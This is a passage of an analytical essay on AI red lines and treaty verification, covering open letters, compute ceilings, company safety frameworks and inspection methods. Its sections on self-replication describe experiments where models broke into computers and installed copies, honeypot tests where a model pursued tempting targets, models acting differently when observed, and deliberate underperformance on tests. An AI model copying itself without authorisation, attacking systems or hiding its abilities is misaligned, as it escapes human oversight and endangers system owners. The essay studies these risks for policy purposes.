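The organisers can reply that a letter isn't meant to be a poll. The Center for AI Safety said its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to create "common knowledge" of the experts who take severe risks seriously, and the Future of Life Institute adopted the same aim in 2025. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave this aim as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

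Suppose ten researchers at a company would each speak out if four of the others did. If none of them knows that the others are willing, all ten keep quiet, and each may take the others' silence for agreement with the company. If five of them promised to speak out on that condition, those five could go ahead together and the other five would join them. Tegmark tried to collect such promises by inviting employees to email him and say they would sign if, for example, five or ten of their colleagues did.

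*Pacing the Frontier* had some success by this standard. Mowshowitz took it as strong evidence that support for avoiding a catastrophe was greater than he had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, became more optimistic about how governments and companies would handle AI, largely because of the letter. Both men follow the AI companies closely, and they learned something from the list of signatories that they had not learned from any survey.

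Readers can learn from a letter only what its signatories clearly agreed to. They now know that over a thousand employees want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it. The anonymous signatures are even less helpful, because a nervous researcher can't tell whether any of them came from her own team.

A letter can also spread a false impression of what its supporters believe. Mowshowitz thinks the 2023 pause letter did this. He declined to sign it but was at first glad it existed, a reaction he later called a mistake. He says opponents have used the letter ever since to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must want an immediate pause, though most people with those worries do not.

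## Whether a forbidden line can be defined precisely enough to test

People can sign a call for limits without agreeing on exactly what to forbid, but governments need a definition before they can accuse anyone of breaking a treaty. A good definition would let two inspectors who distrust each other reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

Drafters can define a forbidden line by what people use AI for, by what a system does or is able to do, or by how much compute was used to train it. Their choice determines what counts as evidence of a violation and when that evidence becomes available.

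| Line drawn by | Example | Evidence of a crossing | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | An army gives AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons | Orders, system designs, operating records | Once somebody has set up the use, and often only after harm |
| Capability | A model can break into well-defended systems | Test results | After training, ideally before release |
| Behaviour | A model copies itself without permission | Logs of what it did | During or after the act, unless a test provokes it first |
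| Input | A developer trains a model with more than 10^24 operations | A count of operations | Before or during training |

The earlier evidence about a model is available, the less it shows about whether the model is dangerous. The number of operations used in training can be worked out before the model exists, but it doesn't show whether the model will hurt anyone. A hacked power station is clear evidence of danger that arrives after the harm is done. Capability tests fall between these two in both timing and how much they show, but it is hard to write a rule based on them, as the example of self-replication shows.

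### Self-replication: the ability, the attempt or the act

The Beijing scientists' red line and the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* both cover systems that can copy themselves without human approval. That wording suggests a ban on an ability, but people give or withhold approval for particular acts. A model that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without it.

Evaluations so far mostly measure whether a model can replicate itself. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI safety institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover four parts of replication: obtaining resources such as money and servers, getting hold of a model's weights (its trained parameters), installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The five frontier models they tested passed many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat.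 According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, the models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies alive for long.

By May 2026, researchers could test the whole sequence. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, told models to find a flaw in another computer, break in, steal the login details, transfer the necessary files and start a working copy. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, given a single prompt, spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, compared with 6% for the older Claude Opus 4. But the Claude models were installing Qwen, because their own weights are not public, so strictly speaking they did not replicate themselves.

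Palisade had also deliberately put security holes in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He added that a model sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every hop would be easy to notice.

Smaller models would be harder to notice. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) described experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* noted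 that they did so in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to complete the whole process by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the usual rate.

If a treaty banned the ability, Qwen3.6-27B might already violate it, depending on how well defended the treaty required the test computers to be. Anyone can download the model, so nobody could withdraw it.

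If a treaty banned only unauthorised acts, none of these experiments would violate it, because a person had asked for the copying. The ban would also miss a model that spreads across the internet on a criminal's orders, since the criminal has explicitly authorised it. To cover that case, the rule would have to require permission from the owners of the computers, and specify whether approval of one copy extends to any further copies it makes.

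A ban on attempts would need tests of what models do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. OpenAI has run such tests for hacking by giving models extremely hard tasks and leaving tempting targets, called honeypots, in the surrounding systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while OpenAI's newer model, Astra, never did. The same method could work for replication. But a model may behave well because it recognises the test, and participants in The Future Society's workshop said that advanced systems had already acted differently under observation.

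The most workable rule would probably combine these readings by prohibiting unauthorised copying and attempts at it, and requiring stronger containment once a model has the ability. Waiting until a model has succeeded would be risky because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, a model spread over many devices has no central point from which it can be shut off.

### Where help with AI research becomes automated research

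One measure of automation is the share of code that AI writes. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. A ban on AI writing most of a developer's code would therefore outlaw Anthropic's current practice. It would also be a poor test of whether AI has automated the research, because an engineer can design every experiment and leave only the coding to Claude.

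Another possible line is AI development with no people involved. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that each new Claude could be built by the previous one, "without human involvement". That line is clear, but it comes at the end of the process of automating development, and a company could avoid crossing it by having somebody click "approve". The Future Society's participants expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

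OpenAI measures speed instead. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". A model also reaches that level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

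Measuring speed comes closer to addressing people's fear that progress will outrun anyone's ability to check it. But the post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this measure would apply too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate first. The arithmetic is plausible, since seven months at five times the old speed amounts to 35 months of progress. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generation or "several months", and for listing no outside evaluators for this category when it released GPT-5.5.

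The post instead proposes stopping when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled people two months, as measured by the research group METR and judged by an independent body. A number is easier to check than "several months". However, testers would need enough two-month tasks and reliable figures for how long people take to complete them, and long tasks are expensive to build.

A treaty could instead list decisions that people must make. For example, a named researcher might have to read the previous model's test results before approving the goals, data and start of every large training run. Company records could show whether this happened, but not whether the researcher understood what she was approving. That weakness would matter more as the models improved.

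### Banning something that doesn't exist yet

Nobody can test whether a system outperforms people at essentially everything until someone has built it, and by then a ban on superintelligence has failed. To work, the ban must prohibit something that comes before superintelligence.

A treaty could prohibit trying to build superintelligence. Several companies say this is their goal, but they could quickly change their mission statements and continue the same work. A treaty could also prohibit abilities likely to come before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone creates a general system that could automate AI research. But a developer might discover that a model had such an ability only after training it, so their agreement limits compute instead.

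Arms control agreements have used early limits like this before. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors could find a violation long before there was a bomb. But developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of AI ability, while the physics of uranium stays the same.

### How quickly a compute limit wears out

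Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^25 operations today and the ceiling is 10^24. The ability comes within the ceiling once the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes about 2.1 years at that rate, or 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years if the requirement falls by a factor of r each year.

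| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.4 years | 9 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixteenfold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The slowest rate comes from a 2020 OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Ho and colleagues studied language models, and the range around their central estimate runs from halving every 14 months to every 5, or about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Sixfold is just above that range and sixteenfold is far above it. The faster rates are still worth considering because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, not how well they write software or find security flaws.

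Even at the threefold rate, a fixed ceiling of 10^24 operations would after five years allow models as capable as one trained today with 2.4 × 10^26 operations, about twelve times the estimated compute for GPT-4.

Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. And a limit on training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses when it answers. Since OpenAI's o-series models, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer, so a model that complies with the limit could gain abilities without further training.

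The simplest remedy is to lower the ceiling. To hold abilities steady at the threefold rate, the parties would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 4 × 10^21 after five. The five-year ceiling would be below the level at which MIRI's agreement starts requiring approval. A limit on unsupervised hardware that started at 16 H100-equivalents would also have to fall, to less than one chip within three years.

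MIRI's restrictions on research would slow the decline itself. If they reduced the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed to train a given ability would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold, instead of 2.1. Parties would probably need both remedies, since some research would continue in secret.

A compute limit is much easier to write and check than a ban on a capability, but the parties would have to keep testing what models trained under the limit can do in order to keep it at the right level. MIRI's agreement allows such testing.

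### Company thresholds as precedents

The organisers of the Global Call treat company safety frameworks as precedents, but say governments would need to harmonise and strengthen the companies' definitions.

Companies' thresholds can differ widely. According to the post on OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, Anthropic used a doubling of the speed of progress, while OpenAI uses a fivefold increase. A model that tripled the speed of progress would cross Anthropic's line but fall well short of OpenAI's.

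OpenAI also decides for itself which dangers to include. Its framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication from the categories it tracks most closely to a list of subjects for further research, where the only planned response is to make it a tracked category again. OpenAI therefore doesn't have the replication red line that the campaign wants. The campaign's examples also include mass persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same revision because, it said, such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

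An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At the High level, a model needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, which is where OpenAI's promise to halt applies. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision allows the company to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one. A treaty with that exception would no longer bind any developer once one had broken it.

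These frameworks are good precedents for describing a dangerous ability, but much weaker ones for deciding independently whether a model has it, or for what should happen next.

### The first model over a Critical line

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, prompted by Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical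 threshold.

A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could take over a computer through a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating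 system.

This is impressive evidence of a dangerous ability, and OpenAI found it before release, when a capability test is most useful. Whether it meets the definition is a matter of judgement. The published examples involve browsers and an operating system, and the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have rated the same results High. OpenAI chose the stricter reading even though this put it at some disadvantage, but a treaty can't depend on every developer doing that.

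OpenAI released Astra despite this finding. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it restricted the most powerful cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with attacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests. About one in twelve therefore got past the model itself, though other filters might have caught those. The framework sets no pass mark for such a test, and OpenAI was still writing many of its security requirements after Astra had come close to the line. By 18 August it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it described would make the rules stricter, but OpenAI was revising the standard while judging its own model.

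Whether Astra would be allowed depends on which red line is applied. It would almost certainly be illegal under a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which even GPT-4 exceeded. The Beijing scientists' line on autonomous cyberattacks would probably forbid it too. The Global Call's cyber example would probably allow it, because that example covers only uncontrolled release. Better tests of Astra wouldn't resolve these differences, because governments have to choose which of the rules they want.

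### Tests that rivals could repeat

Once governments have chosen a red line, better tests could settle whether a model has crossed it. At present, a developer can make a model look more or less dangerous by changing the test. Results in the replication experiments depended on which model's files had to be copied and how much security the researchers had removed. An agreed test would specify the task, the defences, the tools a model may use, the number of attempts and the score that counts as crossing the line. The parties would have to set that score before anyone saw the results.

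If an American and a Chinese laboratory could both run the test on the same model and get about the same score, neither government would have to trust the other's judgement. Open-weight models such as Qwen would be good models to test first, because both sides can already download them.

Closed models are harder to test because their owners would have to give outsiders access, and the test questions would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on them. OpenAI's concern about ExploitBench shows why a published test soon loses its value. An independent body could keep a private supply of new tasks and publish only the method and the scores.

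If a model deliberately underperforms, everyone who tests it could still underestimate its abilities. OpenAI's framework suggests either drawing out the model's full performance or assuming the worst plausible score. Assuming the worst suits a treaty better because it gives developers a reason to prove that their models aren't underperforming.

Testing abilities that depend on human users requires trials with people, as Luca Righetti suggested for biological weapons. The Future Society's participants recommended testing for manipulation with uplift studies, a type of trial that compares the results when people work alone, when they work with AI, and when AI does the whole job. The method would also work for the Beijing line against substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. Governments would have to decide how much help is "substantial" before a study could measure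 whether a particular model provides it.

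## Whether compliance could be verified

A test that two rivals can repeat is useful only if they test the right model. A developer could hand inspectors a harmless model and train a dangerous one in another building. Inspectors would also need to know what other computers the developer has and what they are running.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that inspectors have to check:

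1. The operator of a data centre really did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
4. Nobody has a large data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

A government that wants to cheat will do so where verification is weakest. Monitoring known data centres closely does little good if a hidden one is easy to build. MIRI's agreement adds a further problem because it also restricts research, which may need very few computers.

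### Where the chips are

Under MIRI's agreement, every government would give the technical body a register of its AI chip clusters above the 16-chip limit and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, chip type and chip count, along with serial numbers where available. Inspectors would compare it with the sales records of manufacturers and distributors. A company that bought 5,000 chips but declared 4,000 would have to account for the other 1,000. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their eventual destruction, using cameras and hard-to-forge identity marks.

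This should work well for new chips, which come from a handful of factories. Chips that people already own are harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each. Sales records show who first bought the smuggled chips but not where they are now.

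The size of a cluster affects how easy it is to find and how quickly someone could use it to break the rules. The training times in the table assume 8-bit precision and chips working at half their capacity. The registration dates come from a schedule in the MIRI proposal.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When governments would register such clusters | Value of satellite images for finding it |
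|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Little |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little |

The schedule is sensible because, except for the very largest clusters, governments would register clusters of each size at about the time they could first have completed an illegal training run. It allows far longer than Article V's 120 days for the smallest clusters, which is probably more realistic.

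Clusters of around 1,000 chips may be the most worrying, because one could pass the ceiling in 12 days while using no more electricity than many factories do.

### What the chips are doing

Under Article VII of MIRI's agreement, parties accept continuous monitoring at every declared site. The technical body may use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and security features in the chips. Operators declare the work they run, and the technical body can have some of it rerun as a check. If these methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors make sure they stay off. This fallback works with today's technology and gives owners a reason to help the inspectors.

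The idea of checking training through the chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model being trained. The developer would keep a record of every training run, and an inspector who retrieved a snapshot could ask for the record of the run that produced it. A snapshot with no matching record would suggest a secret run.

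Inspectors can check a developer's record of a training run without repeating the whole run. Suppose the developer saves a copy of its model at 1,000 points during training. An inspector picks a copy at random, trains it to the next saved point with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the developer's copy from that point. If the developer faked 5% of the segments between saved copies, an inspector who reruns 60 random segments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. This takes about 6% as much computing as the original run.

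The two results will usually match only approximately, because large jobs on many chips rarely produce identical numbers twice. A dishonest developer might exploit this margin of error to report results it never computed. Researchers have designed extra tests to catch this, but Baker and colleagues still list it as an open problem.

Rerunning the declared work can show that it happened, but not that the site did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors would compare the declared work with the site's full computing capacity. A hidden job would make the declared work look too slow or the site's power use too high. Inspectors could also install network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and check whether the sample fits the declared job.

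These measurements have a margin of error, which matters a lot when the ceiling is low. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 5% error could hide the work of 500 chips, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in 23 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger-scale activity, with thousands of chips running for several months. On the same assumptions, even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling. Their study therefore doesn't show that inspectors could verify a limit as low as MIRI's.

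Under Article VII, the technical body could also guard against hidden training by making operators use slow connections between chips. Chips that train a large model have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one, so chips with slow connections could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model.

But a data centre that only runs existing models may still be dangerous. OpenAI had already trained the models behind the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so an inspector looking for illegal training would have found nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much harder to check for dangerous uses of existing models than for new training, and they don't know how hard it would be.

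### Which methods are ready

The most precise evidence would come from security features inside the chips. One of these, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model.

Baker and colleagues think such certificates could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in this kind of technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. American inspectors would also have little reason to trust certificates from chips designed in China, and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust certificates from Nvidia chips.

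Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a chip's design after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that developing features that could withstand a capable state's secret attempts to defeat them would take two to five years. Producing new chips with those features might take another four years, though Scher and colleagues hope that owners could adapt existing chips in one or two years.

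| Method | How ready it is | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at data centres | Available now | Access to secret sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Available now | Nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Power sensors and partial rerunning | Partly developed | Unsolved technical problems, and perhaps one sensor per chip |
| Network taps | Weaker versions could fit existing hardware | The strongest versions need redesigned networking equipment |
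| Security features in chips | Basic versions exist | Weak security |

At first, people would have to do most of the verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly found, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. This is encouraging if the two governments are willing to let each other's inspectors in. Otherwise, they would have to wait for the technology or do without a treaty.

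### Sites that nobody declared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods and separates those that states can use without the inspected country's permission from those that require it. The distinction matters most for hidden sites, because a government that has built one will not invite inspectors to see it.

Satellites can find the largest data centres from their buildings, electrical substations and waste heat. Even public images show the transmission lines that supply them. Other industries need as much power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that it still makes aluminium. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

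Under Article X of MIRI's agreement, parties promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, or to conceal sites from them. If evidence points to a particular place, another party can request a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and until then foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The procedure suits a search for hardware much better than a search for research, because nobody could quietly remove thousands of chips from a watched building in a day, but staff could erase files in minutes.

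MIRI's inspection procedure also has a serious flaw, which is that each inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, allows an inspection to go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. A veto would at least look suspicious, but it would also block the inspection meant to resolve such suspicions.

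Article X also relies heavily on national intelligence. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learns. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's cheating, since each would gain by it. But agencies often can't publish their evidence without revealing how they got it, so other countries might have to take an accusation on trust.

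### People who might talk

A large secret project needs many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254, and neither list is likely to include everyone who built and maintained the data centres.

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty would cancel any secrecy agreement that stops an employee from reporting a violation. Parties would have to prevent retaliation and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The draft doesn't include financial rewards for whistleblowers, because a government might see these as paying its citizens to betray it.

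Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared. An engineer whose team trained a model in March could then notice if the declaration left it out. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, so that a government couldn't silence someone by cutting off their phone and email.

Whistleblower programmes are cheap and need no new technology. However, a government could give banned work to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely, and a Chinese engineer would probably risk more than an American one by speaking out. Automation also reduces the number of people who know about a project and could report it. Anthropic's engineers, for example, already leave most of their coding to Claude. People would still have to build and maintain the data centre, so whistleblowing is unlikely to disappear soon as a source of evidence.

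### Research that needs no data centre

Article IX deals with the ban on research. Each party would have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes forbidden work. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who discover something forbidden by accident.

To check compliance internationally, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers now work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. A researcher's own government may oversee her interviews to prevent misconduct. That might protect her from harassment, but it would discourage her from revealing a project that her government had ordered.

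How difficult this is depends on how many people inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues offer rough figures:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions, perhaps tens of millions |

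Two governments could track the careers of 5,000 people, though those people might reasonably object, but they could not track millions. The plan therefore depends on the next important idea coming from someone who is already prominent, or from someone who wants to publish it.

Legal training runs would give inspectors some indirect evidence of banned research. Developers who train models between MIRI's two limits may use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in their code would suggest that someone had done banned research. This would catch careless researchers, but not a group that kept its discovery for a secret project. Inspectors would probably discover large research efforts because they need many people and chips, but might miss small ones. This makes the research ban the part of MIRI's agreement that inspectors are least likely to verify.

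### How the difficulty varies

The other proposals ask inspectors to look for quite different things.

| Rule | What inspectors could look at | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^24 operations | Chips, power use, training records | Small hidden clusters, and work within the margin of error |
| Safety tests before release | The declared model | A second model that nobody declared |
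| Cyber-capable models kept off outside networks | Cables, network settings, traffic | A copy running somewhere else |
| No unauthorised self-copying | Logs at monitored sites | Copies on ordinary computers |
| No AI control of nuclear launches | Military orders and software | Almost everything, unless a state opens its command system |
| A slower pace of automated research | Experiment logs, staff, computer use | Research that looks like ordinary use of a model |

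A cap on large training runs is among the easiest limits to verify because such runs need large, expensive equipment. Rivals find it easy to accept the red line on AI in nuclear command, but it is among the hardest to verify, so governments can agree to it with little risk that anyone will check whether they comply.

Inspectors could check for most of the forbidden behaviours the Global Call lists as examples by testing declared models at known sites. But after training, a dangerous model may need only a few chips to run, and Baker and colleagues do not promise that their methods would detect use on such a small scale. The best time to check whether a model complies with a rule on behaviour is therefore before it leaves a large data centre.

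Automated research falls somewhere in between. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools to pace it. Power use alone wouldn't show whether a model was answering customers or designing its successor, but the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could tell which if they had access to the experiments.

### Protecting secrets

An inspector with enough access to catch a violation may also have enough to steal valuable information. Someone who copied a model's weights, for example, would have the results of the whole training run. Governments would also worry about the theft of military data.

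Baker and colleagues propose that both sides guard a small group of computers together. The inspecting side supplies the machines and makes sure they run the tests correctly. The inspected side controls the room, which might have metal shielding to block radio signals, and checks everything that leaves it. The model goes in, and only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out.

Confidential computing aims to do the same inside a chip. It lets two parties combine secret data in a program that both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute tried an early version in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot shows that the basic idea can work between cooperative partners, but making it work between rival governments would be much harder.

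Sensors and network taps could also be used for spying. To reduce that risk, both sides would use the same simple, published designs, keep the devices off the internet, and take apart a random sample of them.

MIRI's agreement protects secrets less well because the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and the body must log its staff's access to training data. But a French company would still have to trust both governments with the details of its training run, and neither would have to be as open with the company.

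Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites. The two governments would be very unlikely to sign without this exception, but these sites are also where they would be most likely to put a secret project.

### How much detection is enough

Sceptics need only show that one determined government could get past the weakest check, and that the advantage gained might be decisive. Verification also gets harder over time, as chips become more common and training needs fewer of them. Baker and colleagues themselves think it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced AI while people prepare defences against capabilities that will later become widely available. Verification would have to do much more under MIRI's proposed halt, which might last for decades.

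The usual reply is that inspectors don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it in time. If the chance of being caught is p, the government can expect to lose by cheating when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or when p is greater than G ÷ (G + L). The chance of being caught must therefore exceed 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

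Several mediocre checks can work well together. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the combined chance would be 88%. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and would also make national intelligence gathering harder. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would fall to 76%.

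These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. G also depends on what a leader believes about superintelligence. G is small if he thinks nobody could control it, but if he expects it to give him permanent dominance, G could be so large that hardly any realistic detection rate would deter him.

Inspectors also have to detect violations early. Discovering a violation after three months is too late if the training run took 12 days, unless the resulting model is still far from dangerous. This is the best argument for a low ceiling, even though it is harder to check.

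### A trial that could settle part of the argument

Governments could replace some of these guesses with measurements by testing the verification methods. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the methods. Under MIRI's staged plan, the United States and China would test ways of checking chip use before the full agreement begins. They could start testing sooner, because a trial wouldn't require either country to limit its AI.

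In a convincing trial, each country would provide a working data centre. Its operators would run ordinary jobs and sometimes hide a training run of an agreed size among them. Inspectors from the other country would use only the devices and access a treaty would allow, and would have to say each time whether a training run was hidden. A separate team would try to steal a planted secret through the inspection equipment. The countries would then swap roles.

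The countries would have to agree on the pass mark beforehand. If inspectors caught all 29 hidden runs in a trial, for example, the countries could be 95% confident that the true detection rate for runs like those was above 90%. The trial would also need enough sessions with no hidden run to count false alarms, because inspectors who raised the alarm every time would catch every violation. Repeating the trial with smaller hidden runs would show the lowest ceiling the inspectors could check.

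A good result would resolve much of the doubt about declared data centres, while a bad one would be a strong reason not to rely on a compute cap yet. Testing whether undeclared sites can be found would need a separate exercise, in which each government set up a small cluster in its own territory and challenged the other to locate it. Both might refuse, because a successful search would reveal how good the searcher's intelligence is. A ban on research would be even harder to test this way, because inspectors who found nothing wouldn't know whether any banned research had taken place.

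## Which countries must join, and what happens to violators

Inspectors can report a hidden training run, but someone else has to make its owner stop. That is difficult if the owner is a country that never joined the agreement or is too powerful to punish.

Countries outside an agreement matter because the leading AI developers are close in capability. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are rough, and they cover catching up with today's best models, not building superintelligence. Still, a halt meant to last for decades would need almost every capable country to join.

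### Why a country might stay out

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants individual countries to pause immediately, but does not expect their pauses to last long if their rivals carry on. A country that stays out can do what economists call free riding, benefiting from the safety that other countries' pauses provide while it keeps developing AI itself.

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to limit AI or race. The numbers, which are invented for illustration, show how much each state values the result, with A's first.

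| | B limits AI | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits AI** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gives A one extra point whatever B does, and vice versa. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. This prisoner's dilemma is why an agreement is necessary.

Penalties can deter states from racing. If a racing state has a probability *p* of being caught and then faces a penalty *c*, its average penalty is *pc*, and racing stops being worthwhile once *pc* is greater than 1. The penalty therefore has to be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all violators, and above 10 if they catch one in ten, which is far more than a state could gain by racing.

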